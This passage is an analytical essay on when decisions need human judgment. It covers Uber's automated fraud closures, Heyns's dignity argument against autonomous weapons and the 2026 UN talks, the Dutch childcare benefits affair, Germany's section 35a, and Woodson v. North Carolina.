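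A fraud score is calibrated if, for example, about 90 of every 100 drivers it rates as 90% likely to be cheating are cheating. An outsider can check this against the results, but no one could check the risk team in Kraków this way. On accuracy, Huq's position looks stronger than it did in 2020, because only the programs have improved since then. An honest driver would be better off with software that wrongly accuses one person in 100 than with two conscientious employees who wrongly accuse five.

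Some automated decisions are too numerous for a human to make one by one. The Amsterdam court counted Uber's price-setting as an automated decision because every ride has a price and the prices together determine a driver's income. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a collective claim from 2026, argues that Uber also lacks a legal basis for setting pay and allocating rides in this way. If the claim succeeds, having an employee approve every fare would hardly be a workable remedy. Drivers would gain more from limits on the formula and a way to challenge its effects on them.

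Calibration has a limit, however, because it describes groups. Suppose Uber closes 1,000 accounts that a perfectly calibrated system rates as 95% likely to be fraudulent. About 50 of those drivers are innocent. The regulator can predict that number from the system's calibration but can't identify the drivers, and the system has already used all the information it has. Somebody has to find new information, and the innocent drivers are most likely to have it.

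In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Urban argue that rules for testing and designing whole systems are not enough, and that individuals also need a right to challenge an AI decision, modelled on due process. This differs from a right to a human decision because the software may still decide first. They classify such rights by whether they use fixed rules or broad standards, and whether they provide only a procedure or also substantive rights. For drivers, a fixed rule might give Uber ten days to reply to an objection, while a broad standard would require a fair hearing. A substantive right might bar Uber from ever treating it as fraud when a driver cancels a ride because a passenger was threatening. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to tell the person what it has done about such a challenge, but it does not specify which arguments must succeed, so much still depends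 on the company.

Letting people contest decisions can also improve accuracy where human review of every decision would reduce it. The earlier reviewer, who catches 60% of wrong outputs and overrides 4% of right ones, would raise errors from 50 to 58 by reviewing all 1,000 closures. Suppose instead that the reviewer sees only the cases of 100 drivers who object, 40 of whom are innocent. The reviewer then restores 24 innocent drivers and two or three guilty ones, and errors fall to about 28, because 40% of the reviewed drivers are innocent, compared with 5% of all 1,000.

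That result depends on who objects. If 80% of the guilty drivers also objected, the reviewer would reinstate about 30 of them, and errors would rise to about 56. Innocent people may also stay silent. Many of the people whom Michigan accused of fraud never answered its questionnaires, and PPC Land cites a 2026 survey for the AP in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could demand that a person step in. A system that waits for objections works best for people who are confident, well informed and able to go without income while they argue. Having a human decide in advance also protects everyone else, even if it is less efficient.

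Drivers also find it difficult to contest an accusation without knowing its details. Uber told three of the four drivers only that they had committed fraud. A driver who knew the charge was twelve cancellations on a certain evening could have sent a photograph of the closed street. Without that detail, even a patient interviewer with full authority would have heard little more than a denial.

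## Autonomous weapons: whether dignity requires a human decision

The strong dignity argument has higher stakes for autonomous weapons than for Uber's drivers. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The argument holds that letting a machine decide to kill someone wrongs that person, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier, and even if the person is an enemy fighter whom a soldier could lawfully kill. Many critics fear that these weapons will hit the wrong people, but the dignity argument would still apply if they never did.

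Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, brought the argument to the United Nations as its independent expert on unlawful killings. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, asked states to suspend some work on autonomous weapons. He called the question of whether machines may decide to kill an "overriding consideration", because if they may not, no level of technical competence could justify their use.

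### The argument step by step

Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, separates two questions. "Can they do it?" asks whether the weapons can follow the laws of war at least as well as people do. "Should they do it?" assumes that they can. His answer to the second question has five steps:

1. The right to life forbids arbitrary killing. Fighters whom the law allows others to kill lose much of its protection, but they keep their right to dignity.
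2. A killing is arbitrary unless a human being has deliberated and concluded that force is necessary in the case at hand.
3. People cannot delegate this decision to a machine, because they have no authority to use lethal force without applying their own minds.
4. Those who program or activate a fully autonomous weapon decide in advance about hypothetical situations, so nobody deliberates about the actual one.
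5. A fully autonomous weapon therefore violates the rights to life and dignity of the people it kills, however accurate it is.

Heyns's argument depends mostly on the claim that killing without human deliberation is arbitrary. He takes this claim from the philosopher Peter Asaro, who finds it implicit in the laws of war. Heyns thinks people would refuse to let a computer impose a death sentence even if lawyers could not tell its rulings from a judge's. He also compares autonomous weapons to mandatory death sentences, which a legislature fixes before anyone has heard the case. These comparisons give the claim some support, but people may reject computer judges mainly because they expect mistakes. A court also has time to hear a defendant, while soldiers often have to act in an emergency.

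The demand for deliberation is based on the idea that each person is separate and irreplaceable. On this view, a machine reduces its target to an object to destroy. It also removes a restraint, because a soldier must believe that a killing is warranted as well as legally permitted, and some soldiers hold back. Heyns gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German pilot who came upon a damaged American bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety.

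Heyns requires human deliberation only "somewhere in the decision-making loop" that leads to an attack, not before every shot. He doubts that a weapon is fully autonomous if a programmer has picked out a particular man and the weapon recognises his face soon after launch.

### Two strikes on one truck

Suppose an enemy fighter is driving a truck full of shells along an empty road. In one version, an officer watches him through a drone's camera for several minutes, considers whether the army could stop the truck some other way, and fires. In the other, a commander activated a drone that morning to attack ammunition trucks on that road. Its software picks out the same truck from the same images and fires the same missile at the same moment. The driver dies instantly in both versions, and the missile harms nobody else.

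The driver's experience is the same either way. Heyns accepts that people under attack seldom have a real chance to appeal to the attacker's humanity, but says that a human attacker at least leaves room for hope. He adds that knowing a machine may kill them affects people's dignity while they are alive. That fear could be a serious harm, but it depends on what people believe, and an army could cause it by spreading rumours about weapons it doesn't have.

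The driver also had a chance of being spared by the officer. If officers spare one lawful target in 50, then 20 drivers in 1,000 survive who would otherwise have died. This is a real benefit in outcomes, but the army could match it by programming the drone to spare one driver in 50 at random. Anyone who finds that inadequate must care not only about the driver's chances but also about whether somebody considered sparing him.

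The difference is easier to see for the attacker. The officer must live with having decided that this man should die, whereas the commander has decided only that any ammunition truck on the road that day should burn. In his 2013 report, Heyns wrote that a human being must "internalize (or assume responsibility for) the cost of each life lost". He later wrote that autonomous weapons can also injure the dignity of the people in whose name they kill, by taking away those people's ability to make a moral choice.

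The two strikes also differ in what an investigator can learn afterward. Asked why this man had to die, the officer might answer that the truck was about to reach the front and there was no bridge left to destroy. The commander can explain only why the army attacks ammunition trucks. The army could still make the commander answer for every death the drone causes, so someone can be held responsible for either strike. But in the drone's strike, nobody judged that this driver's death was necessary. The strong argument depends on whether the attacker owed him that judgment.

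### A wrong the victim never notices

The best reply to the objection that both drivers are equally dead is that the wrong lies in how the attacker decided. People can wrong someone who never finds out. A judge who signs a prison sentence without opening the file seems to wrong the prisoner even if the sentence happens to be right. Heyns cites the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that force on the battlefield can be justified only if it remains a relationship between persons. An attacker who leaves the choice to software no longer has that relationship with the target.

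A sceptic can ask what the deliberation is for. Judges should read files mainly because they make mistakes when they don't. If soldiers should deliberate for the same reason, a machine that makes fewer mistakes serves that purpose better. The strong argument works only if human deliberation matters in itself, and nothing else about the two strikes supports that claim. Some people will find it obvious that a killing nobody considered is worse, while others will see no difference between the two deaths.

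Heyns also objected that autonomous weapons respond to their surroundings in a generic way and do not consider the unique circumstances of each case. That was reasonable in 2017, but a current AI model can study the details of a case and write out the reasons for and against firing. A defender of the argument now has to say that this doesn't count as weighing a life. Heyns said something like this when he held that machines lack morality and mortality and by their nature cannot understand what it means to take a life. But the argument then depends on what machines are, which is harder to establish than what they do.

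### Artillery and bombing

Artillery crews fire at map coordinates and bomber crews attack buildings, and they seldom know who is there. If killing people without considering them as individuals violates their dignity, then much of ordinary warfare violates it too. The law allows commanders to attack categories of people, such as members of an enemy force, without identifying anyone in particular.

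A defender could accept that artillery also wrongs the people it kills. This is consistent, but it gives no special reason to ban autonomous weapons. Alternatively, a defender could reply that an artillery commander deliberates about attacking a particular position at a particular time for a particular reason, even if not about each victim. Heyns would probably say this, since he allows deliberation to happen anywhere in the loop. But a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against one convoy for the next 20 minutes has also deliberated about an attack. The argument would then rule out only weapons that search so widely, or for so long, that nobody had a particular attack in mind. That is easier to defend than a ban on every autonomous weapon, but it no longer requires anyone to weigh an individual's life.

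Landmines are an imperfect precedent, because the ban on them doesn't show what states would do about a mine that killed only soldiers. Heyns counts the absence of human deliberation among the reasons for banning mines. But mines also can't tell a soldier from a child, and his report gives indiscriminate effects as a ground for banning weapons.

### Whether dignity stands for something else

"Dignity" may be just another name for accuracy or accountability. A related complaint is that such words are too vague to settle anything. Chengeta notes in *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate* that some scholars would leave "humanity" out of the discussion for this reason.

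Comparing the two strikes is a way to check why someone objects to the drone. If they stop objecting on learning that it is accurate, they were worried about accuracy. They were worried about accountability if they stop once the army names a commander who will answer for each death. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) also distinguish accountability from having a moral agent make the decision, listing them as different functions of human control over weapons.

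Many of the reasons in the 2017 paper are about accuracy. Heyns warns that war may be too complex for software and that machines that learn can behave unpredictably. Better machines would weaken these reasons for caution. Heyns recognises this, and calls objections that depend on the state of technology "pragmatic". Only the claim about deliberation would still apply to a weapon that worked perfectly.

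### The cost of refusing a better weapon

Suppose that soldiers mistakenly kill 100 civilians in 1,000 attacks, and that an autonomous weapon would kill 40. Refusing to use it would mean 60 more civilian deaths. Heyns takes this possibility seriously. He calls human compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low", and describes how a robot could approach a suspicious person and shoot only if fired upon, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot at once. He would still reject full autonomy, because he thinks the right to life protects a dignified life, not merely biological existence.

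This is hard to accept, partly because enemy fighters get the benefit of a human decision while civilians die as a result. Nobody weighed those civilians' lives either, because the soldiers who killed them mistook them for someone else. Dignity might justify a small loss of accuracy, but it is difficult to see why a fighter's claim to a human decision should outweigh 60 lives.

A defender of human decisions can try to avoid choosing between them and saving more civilians by letting software stop attacks but not start them. If soldiers chose every target and the software blocked 60 of the 100 mistaken killings, the army would save as many civilians as it would with the autonomous weapon, and a person would still decide each attack. This fits Heyns's view that judges may use computers to inform their decisions, and that commanders may even have a duty to use technology that improves targeting.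 But it would not help where people are too slow to act or where the machine is better at finding the right target, so in those cases the defender still has to say how many lives a human decision is worth.

### Weighing a life in five seconds

The strong argument implies a demanding test of whether oversight is meaningful. A person must weigh the individual target's life, which means knowing whom or what they are about to attack, considering whether the killing is necessary in the circumstances, and being free to refuse. An officer who approves 60 targets in five minutes has five seconds for each, so fails the test even if the list is accurate. A supervisor with a veto can fail too. Heyns pointed out in 2013 that robots may decide in nanoseconds, using information the supervisor can't access, which in practice leaves the supervisor out of the loop.

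A test based on accuracy asks only whether the attack hits the right target. A test based on lawfulness asks whether it follows three rules: distinction (attack fighters and military objects, not civilians), proportionality (don't cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage) and precaution (take all feasible steps to spare civilians). The tests give different answers:

| Attack | Did a person weigh this target's life? | Was it the right target? | Was it lawful? |
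|---|---|---|---|
| An officer studies one fighter, then fires | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it followed the three rules |
| An officer approves 60 accurate targets in five minutes | No | Yes | Yes, if the attacks followed the three rules |
| An autonomous weapon correctly picks out a fighter | No | Yes | Yes, if it followed the three rules |
| Gunners shell an enemy position without knowing who is there | No | Yes | Yes, if it followed the three rules |
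| An officer deliberates carefully, but mistakes a civilian for a fighter | Yes, but under a false belief | No | Possibly, if the mistake was reasonable |

The last of the five attacks is the worst for the person killed, even though the officer deliberated. The dignity test can therefore add to the other two tests but not replace them.

### What states have agreed

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the group's draft of 18 December, says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the weapons comply with international law.

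The measures in the draft follow from that aim. States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, and be able to deactivate it. In Baum and Laux's terms, much of this is anticipatory control. The commander in the truck example could comply with these measures without thinking about any driver. The draft calls for a human assessment of legal obligations and "due regard for ethical considerations", but it doesn't require anyone to weigh an individual's life.

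This wording mainly serves error correction, if an unlawful attack counts as an error. Another part of the draft serves accountability, because it says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Stop Killer Robots (2026), an alliance of campaign groups, welcomed that part and argued that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would do more for dignity. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, proposed one in August. Human Rights Watch also asked for such a ban in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), its statement to the experts on 1 September, though it was willing to leave the ban for later negotiations. Even this ban would not fully meet the demands of the strong argument, because a drone could still target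 an ammunition truck, which is an object, and kill the driver.

The experts adopted their final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that day that the text's description of an autonomous weapon covers a weapon that chooses its own targets within a class. The chair distinguished this from an attack on a specific group, such as a particular formation, that personnel have identified themselves. This is close to the difference between deliberating about an attack and merely approving a type of attack. Turkey stated for the record that it understands the references to "control and human judgment" as setting no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct control.

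The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, shows that states remained far apart. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Russia said that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but that each state should decide what form that control takes. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought the weapons could reduce harm.

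ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the treaty's members agreed in Geneva on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), around 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. If the accord keeps the December draft's reasoning, human control will be a means of making attacks lawful. A state whose weapons followed the law better without a person could then argue that very little human control was "context-appropriate".

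## The Dutch childcare benefits affair: the power to depart from a rule

An officer's deliberation about whether to kill someone is pointless unless the officer is free to hold fire. For years, Dutch officials and judges decided whether parents had to repay childcare benefits. For most of that time, they either were not free to exempt anyone from repayment or believed they were not.

The Dutch state has helped parents pay for childcare since 2005. The Benefits department of the tax authority pays an advance based on the costs parents expect, and parents pay the rest as a "personal contribution". In the early years, the department sometimes checked the costs as much as five years later. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, the department reclaimed the whole year's benefit if a contract lacked a signature or parents couldn't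 prove that they had paid their full contribution, even though the money had already gone to the childminder. Parents with the lowest incomes received the largest benefits, so they generally faced the largest demands.

The legal scholar Michiel Scheltema gave a simplified example based on a real case. A family receives €10,000 and has to add €1,300. An inspection finds proof of €1,000 of that contribution but not of the other €300, and the family must repay the entire €10,000.

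If the department suspected a family of malice or gross negligence, it also refused to adjust the repayments to their income. The family had 24 months to pay, and the tax authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home. From 2012 the department labelled between 25,000 and 35,000 people as suspected of malice or gross negligence. When the government later checked a random sample of these labels, it could not justify 94% of them, because officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no evidence of abuse or had not properly told the parent why they suspected it.

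### How the law came to leave no room

Two statutes governed these demands. The Childcare Act made the benefit depend on the parents' means and their childcare costs. Section 26 of the General Act on Means-Tested Benefits made people liable for the full amount of any recovery. Neither contained a rule that a gap of €300 cancels a benefit of €10,000.

In 2009 the department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the benefit at zero for parents who had paid no contribution. He advised it to assess each case individually and thought a partial benefit was possible, but called a zero benefit "arguable". The department chose zero because it believed these parents were committing fraud. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, accepted this, and the department later treated administrative errors in the same way.

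Officials then treated the court's approval as a reason not to reconsider. In 2012 Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, wanted to collect only the missing contributions from one group of parents. After a new ruling that December, his officials told him that full recovery was the only legal option left, and he gave in. Two years later, tax officials themselves proposed reclaiming only unpaid contributions. Officials at the social affairs ministry opposed this, and nobody gave their minister a concrete proposal.

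A general principle of proportionality in Dutch administrative law forbids decisions whose harm is out of proportion to their purpose, but it applies only where a statute gives officials discretion. In 2016 the Council of State held that the benefits statutes gave them none, so it did not consider whether a demand for repayment was disproportionate. Some lower courts had sided with parents, but the department appealed and the Council of State overruled them, according to the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, an advisory body of constitutional experts.

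In the 2016 case, the department argued that it had no power to reduce a demand and did not want that power. It thought forgiving parents who could prove, say, 95% of their costs would be arbitrary and would change how parents behaved. In 2019 it added that parents would risk nothing by overstating their costs if they lost only the excess. Although this is a good reason to penalise people who lie, it is a poor reason to take €10,000 from somebody who has lost a receipt.

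The Venice Commission concluded that the department could have chosen a milder reading of the law from the start instead of the strict one. It also blamed parliament for passing a harsh law that restricted the courts. Officials therefore had more power than they believed, but by 2016 an official who acted on the milder reading would have been defying the highest court.

### What the software did

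Software helped choose which applications the department checked, but it did not determine how much a family had to repay. The risk model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory. Staff then checked the selected applications by hand.

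This extra human attention harmed families because the more closely staff examined a file, the more likely they were to find a missing signature, which could cost the family a year's benefit. Removing nationality from the model would have distributed these demands more fairly without reducing any of them.

Other parents came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used. A special team investigated agencies, and the department stopped payments to whole groups of the agencies' clients. Officials assumed that about 80% of such a group were in the wrong, but the Dutch House of Representatives found no figures to support this. In the best-known case, which affected about 300 families, investigators found no evidence of fraud at the agency.

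People took part at every stage, as checkers, case managers, lawyers, ministers and judges. Some case managers warned that the policy was doing harm, but their warnings did not reach senior managers or had no effect on them. Another reviewer would only have applied the same rule.

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position. It ruled that the Childcare Act allowed a benefit for the costs parents could prove, and that Section 26 allowed the department to reduce a repayment in special circumstances. That December the cabinet introduced proportionate benefits. In 2020 parliament added a general hardship clause, which lets officials depart from the rules where following them would cause undue harm. The Council of State's advisory division had recommended such a clause in 2004. The cabinet had refused because, in effect, the department had to work like a machine to handle so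 many payments. Parliament had passed only a narrow clause about people's assets.

The wording of both provisions was still the same when the court changed its mind. The law professor Bert Marseille told the inquiry that the judges should have admitted that their reading of the Childcare Act had been wrong all along. He thought they had chosen to be helpless. But he found that Section 26 did impose a strict rule, so on that point the court did more than correct a misreading.

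### Equity and the absent lawmaker

The classic account of what the court did with Section 26 is Aristotle's *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle argues that laws have to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is always correct. The lawmaker therefore writes down what is right in most cases, knowing it will be wrong in some. When one of those cases arises, the judge should decide as the lawmaker would if present. Aristotle compares such a decision to the lead ruler that some builders used, which bent to the shape of each stone.

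Aristotle also describes an equitable person as someone who takes less than they are due, even with the law on their side. A tax authority that is legally entitled to €10,000 but asks for only €300 would be doing this. Aristotle considers such restraint justice rather than mercy because it corrects a fault in the law.

It is unclear what the Dutch lawmakers would have decided if they had been present. They created the benefit to pay for childcare, and Scheltema's family had spent it on childcare. The Dutch House of Representatives found no sign that lawmakers had actively wanted an all-or-nothing approach. But the lawmakers had considered a general hardship clause and left it out. They might have said that they never meant a family to lose €10,000 over €300, or that they had meant officials to make no exceptions.

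The first answer seems more likely, since refusing officials a general power to make exceptions is different from choosing this penalty for this fault. But officials who follow what they think parliament would have wanted, instead of what it enacted, are partly making the law themselves. A hardship clause in the statute largely avoids this problem because parliament then authorises the exceptions.

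A better general rule would also have prevented much of the harm without any individual judgment. Scheltema's family could prove €11,000 of its €11,300 in costs. If the benefit had shrunk in proportion, a program could have calculated that the family owed about €265. Equity is for the cases that even a good formula gets wrong. Suppose a childminding agency goes bankrupt and its records disappear. A parent can prove almost none of the costs, but neighbours and a teacher confirm that the childminder looked after the child every day. The formula would reduce the benefit almost to zero, so somebody would need the power to depart from it.

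### Individual justice

Equity corrects a rule in an exceptional case, whereas individual justice means judging every case without comparing it to others. Binns distinguishes individual justice from consistency and nondiscrimination, and thinks only people can judge cases this way.

The Dutch rule would have been unjust even if the department had applied it consistently, accurately and with less discrimination. Consistency would have meant that two families who were each missing proof of €300 both lost their whole benefit. A risk model without nationality would have discriminated less, but the families it selected would have faced the same demands. The department could also have been right that €300 was missing and still have treated the family unjustly.

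Individual justice can conflict with the fairness that computer scientists try to build into models. They often define "individual fairness" as giving similar people similar results. Binns (2019) points out that this contradicts individual justice, despite the similar name, because it depends on comparing people. An official who reduces one family's debt after hearing its story may be unable to explain why a similar family had to pay in full last month.

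Binns warns that a new inequality may arise if a program handles most cases and people review only some of them. A family with a lawyer might get an official to consider its hardship, while the formula alone decides other families' cases.

Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, gives another reason to distrust decisions about a person based on what other people did. Suppose 99% of the people at a concert sneaked in, and the authorities prosecute you because you were there. You bought a ticket, but that makes no difference, because the only evidence against you is other people's behaviour. Even if the Dutch officials had been right that 80% of an agency's clients were in the wrong, the honest clients would have been in the same position, because keeping every receipt would not have stopped the department from suspending their payments.

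### People generalise too

The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer had already answered this kind of argument in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He held that decisions that seem to be about one individual also rest on generalisations, although we may not notice them. An official who believes a mother because she can describe the childminder's flat in detail is relying on the generalisation that people who give such details are usually telling the truth. If Schauer is right, human and statistical judgment differ in degree, and a crude human generalisation may be worse than a careful statistical one.

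*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It reports that simple decision trees using a few facts can accurately model judges' bail decisions. But a model can match most of a judge's decisions and still miss the ones that matter for equity. If a judge departs from a rule only in the one case in 20 that deserves an exception, applying the rule without exceptions will match 95% of the judge's decisions.

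Schauer shows that human judgment also relies on generalisation, but that doesn't make all evidence equal. Geddes compares two ways of showing that an Uber car injured a pedestrian: an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time identifies the car as an Uber, or 80% of the ride-hailing cars in the area belong to Uber. The probabilities are the same, and Schauer could add that we trust the witness only because of how reliable such witnesses usually are. But if the car had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, whereas the market share would have stayed the same. People therefore have good reason to want decisions that respond to facts about them, even if every such decision involves some generalisation.

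A risk model with a few dozen indicators can't respond to a fact that its indicators don't record. A current language model can read the whole file, including a parent's letter about the bankrupt agency, and can explain why the usual formula would be unfair. It still relies on what it learned from other cases, but so does a judge with 20 years of experience, so this objection can't disqualify the model without also disqualifying the judge.

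This weakens the claim that only humans can provide individual justice. One could still argue that a person should make exceptions because a public official should answer for them, but that is an argument about accountability. A single model used for every case may also make the same mistake everywhere. In the Netherlands, lower-court judges and case managers disagreed with the strict reading, which was a sign that something was wrong. An agency that used one model would need another way to get such warnings, and it would have to act on them, which the Dutch department did not do for years.

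### Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act

Under German law, whether a person must be involved depends on the kind of decision. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated administrative decisions only where a legal provision permits them and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is the freedom to choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, and German statutes often signal it with the word "may". A margin of assessment is room to judge whether a vague condition is met, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post.

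The rule keeps a person involved where a statute leaves something to judge, but a legislature can permit automation by removing the discretion. Suppose that, by law, an authority "may reduce a repayment that would cause undue hardship". Parliament could instead require the authority to halve the repayment if household income is below €20,000, and a program could then decide every case.

Some families would benefit, because everyone below the limit would get the reduction without having to plead for it. But a family with an income of €20,100 and a seriously ill child would get nothing. Section 35a doesn't prevent this trade-off, but it usually requires the legislature to make it openly in a statute.

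Courts and agencies can also remove discretion by interpretation. Under the Council of State's 2016 reading of Dutch law, officials had no discretion when they reclaimed a benefit, so a rule like section 35a would not have prevented full automation of repayment demands. After the 2019 rulings, the same rule would have required a person to be involved, although the Dutch provisions had not changed. An agency that wants to automate therefore has a reason to argue that it has no discretion.

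### A test for individual judgment

An overseer can provide individual judgment only under four conditions:

- **Legal power to depart from the rule.** The overseer must also know about this power. Dutch officials had argued in court that they lacked it, and then had to act accordingly.
- **Access to facts outside the system's inputs.** A missing payment in a database doesn't show whether a parent lied, lost a receipt or trusted a dishonest agency. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) describes a second parliamentary inquiry, which found that digitisation and budget cuts had left people with less help in completing forms while agencies punished their often innocent mistakes more harshly.
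- **Time to consider the case.** Without it, officials fall back on simple rules, which can be too generous as well as too harsh. To compensate victims quickly, the Dutch government offered at least €30,000 after a light first check. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that at least 20,000 recipients of compensation were not really victims.
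- **No penalty for departures as such.** Managers may criticise a badly reasoned exception, but must not count every override as a mistake. The Dutch department received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that sum every year by reducing the number of benefits it awarded incorrectly. This gave it a financial reason to find fault with parents' claims.

A hardship clause gives officials only the legal power to make an exception. The Australian officers also had that power when they unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments. In *Algorithmic Rule*, a book about automation in Swedish public administration, Vinge and Fjaestad (2025) observe that employees often find it difficult, and sometimes impossible, to reject a system's proposed decision. An official who has to argue with a manager, fill in extra forms and miss a target to help one family will probably not make exceptions often,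 even with the legal power to do so.

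## Mandatory death sentences in Woodson v. North Carolina: room for mercy

In 1974, North Carolina's legislature made death the only sentence for first-degree murder. Once a jury had convicted someone, neither the jury nor the judge could choose prison instead, whatever they had learned about the person. The sentence followed from the verdict as automatically as if a computer program had produced it.

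North Carolina was trying to fix the opposite problem, which was that juries in Georgia, Texas and most other states with the death penalty had been free to choose between death and prison without any guidance. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the death sentences of three men whose juries had that freedom, one convicted of murder and two of rape. Justice Stewart compared their sentences to being struck by lightning, because many equally guilty people had gone to prison while these three were among a "capriciously selected random handful" sentenced to death. Justice White saw no meaningful basis for distinguishing the few sentenced to death from the many who were not. He thought juries had shown mercy so often that the death penalty no longer deterred anyone.

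Some states responded by giving juries guidance. North Carolina was one of ten that removed the choice, at least for certain crimes.

On 3 June 1974, four men robbed a convenience store in North Carolina. James Tyrone Woodson had been drinking heavily, and according to the prosecution's evidence, Luby Waxton hit him and threatened to kill him to make him come along. Woodson kept watch from the car while Waxton and Leonard Tucker went inside, where Waxton shot the cashier dead. Tucker testified for the prosecution, pleaded guilty to lesser charges and was sentenced to 20 to 30 years in prison. Waxton offered to make the same plea, but the prosecutor refused. Woodson refused to plead guilty to any charge, saying Waxton had coerced him. The jury convicted both Woodson and Waxton of first-degree murder, which carried a mandatory death sentence.

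Tucker went into the store and carried out the money, while Woodson stayed in the car. The statute took away the jury's power to choose between death and prison, but the prosecutor could still choose whom to expose to the death penalty.

### The ruling and the dissents

In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the death sentences by a vote of five to four. Justices Stewart, Powell and Stevens wrote the main opinion. Justices Brennan and Marshall agreed with the result because they thought the death penalty was always unconstitutional.

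The three justices relied partly on history. In 1791 every state had mandatory death sentences, but jurors often acquitted plainly guilty defendants to spare them from execution. Legislatures first reduced the number of capital crimes and then, starting with Tennessee in 1838, let juries choose the sentence. In Washington, D.C., which kept the mandatory penalty until 1962, juries convicted in only 12 of 60 first-degree murder trials between July 1953 and February 1960. The justices concluded that Americans had rejected automatic death sentences as too harsh.

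The same history suggested that North Carolina's law had "simply papered over" the problem of jury discretion identified in *Furman*. Some juries would go on acquitting people to save their lives, with no standards to guide them and no court able to review their decisions.

The justices' third reason was that respect for humanity requires a court to consider a person's character, record and crime before imposing a death sentence. The North Carolina law barred courts from considering "compassionate or mitigating factors" and treated the people it condemned as a "faceless, undifferentiated mass". For punishments other than death, the justices considered individual sentencing good policy but not a constitutional requirement.

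Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, disputed the history. He argued that legislatures may have given juries a choice only to stop guilty people from going free, since a conviction needed all 12 jurors and a single opponent of the death penalty could block it. The three justices replied that an acquittal needed all 12 jurors too, and that courts had regularly kept opponents of the death penalty off capital juries.

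Rehnquist also pointed out that the Court had upheld Georgia's new law on the same day, although a Georgia jury could still spare a murderer without giving a reason. An appeals court might overturn an unusual death sentence, but could do nothing about the "fortunate few" whom juries spared arbitrarily. White, dissenting in the companion case *Roberts v. Louisiana*, similarly complained that the three justices had condemned mandatory laws both for giving juries too little discretion and for leaving them too much. White also thought a state could decide that some crimes are so serious that everyone who commits them deserves death, whatever their character.

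Rehnquist's best argument was that because nobody can undo an execution, courts should take special care to establish who committed the murder, but he saw no reason for them to study the murderer's life as well. If human judgment served only to correct errors, he would be right, since nothing about Woodson's childhood could show that the jury had convicted the wrong man. The ruling makes sense only if a death sentence can be wrong even for someone who committed exactly the crime the law describes.

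### Mercy and equity

A mandatory death sentence could be wrong in two ways. Woodson's drunkenness, his fear of Waxton and his minor part in the robbery suggest that he deserved less than the law prescribed. Sparing him for those reasons would be equity, because it corrects a rule that fits his case badly. Mercy can also mean sparing someone whom the rule rightly condemns. Jurors might agree that a man who planned a murder, carried it out sober and offers no excuse deserves to die, but send him to prison after hearing him speak to the victim's mother. They wouldn't think the law was mistaken, and they might not spare the next murderer who said the same words.

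People often describe equity as mercy. *Mercy* describes how President Obama reduced the sentence of a drug offender named Jones to the 16 years she had already served. Obama explained such decisions by saying the punishment "didn't fit the crime". That was a reason of justice, and it would have applied to every offender in the same position.

The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy posed a dilemma about mercy. If a judge is lenient because the offender deserves less punishment, the judge is only being just, and mercy adds nothing. If the offender deserves the full punishment, a lenient judge fails to do justice, which is a judge's job. *Above the Sceptred Sway* (Ransome, 2008) finds that several recent attempts to reconcile mercy with justice fail.

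Murphy's own solution was to look for mercy among people who have a claim they can give up. A lender who is owed $1,000 can forgive the debt without wronging anyone, because the money was the lender's to claim. A judge has no such claim against a murderer. Ransome likewise defends mercy as a virtue outside the law. But mercy may still have a place within criminal law, because the public holds the claim to punishment and can authorise someone to give it up. Constitutions let governors and presidents pardon people, and many laws let juries be lenient. A judge who may only apply a fixed sentence has no such authority.

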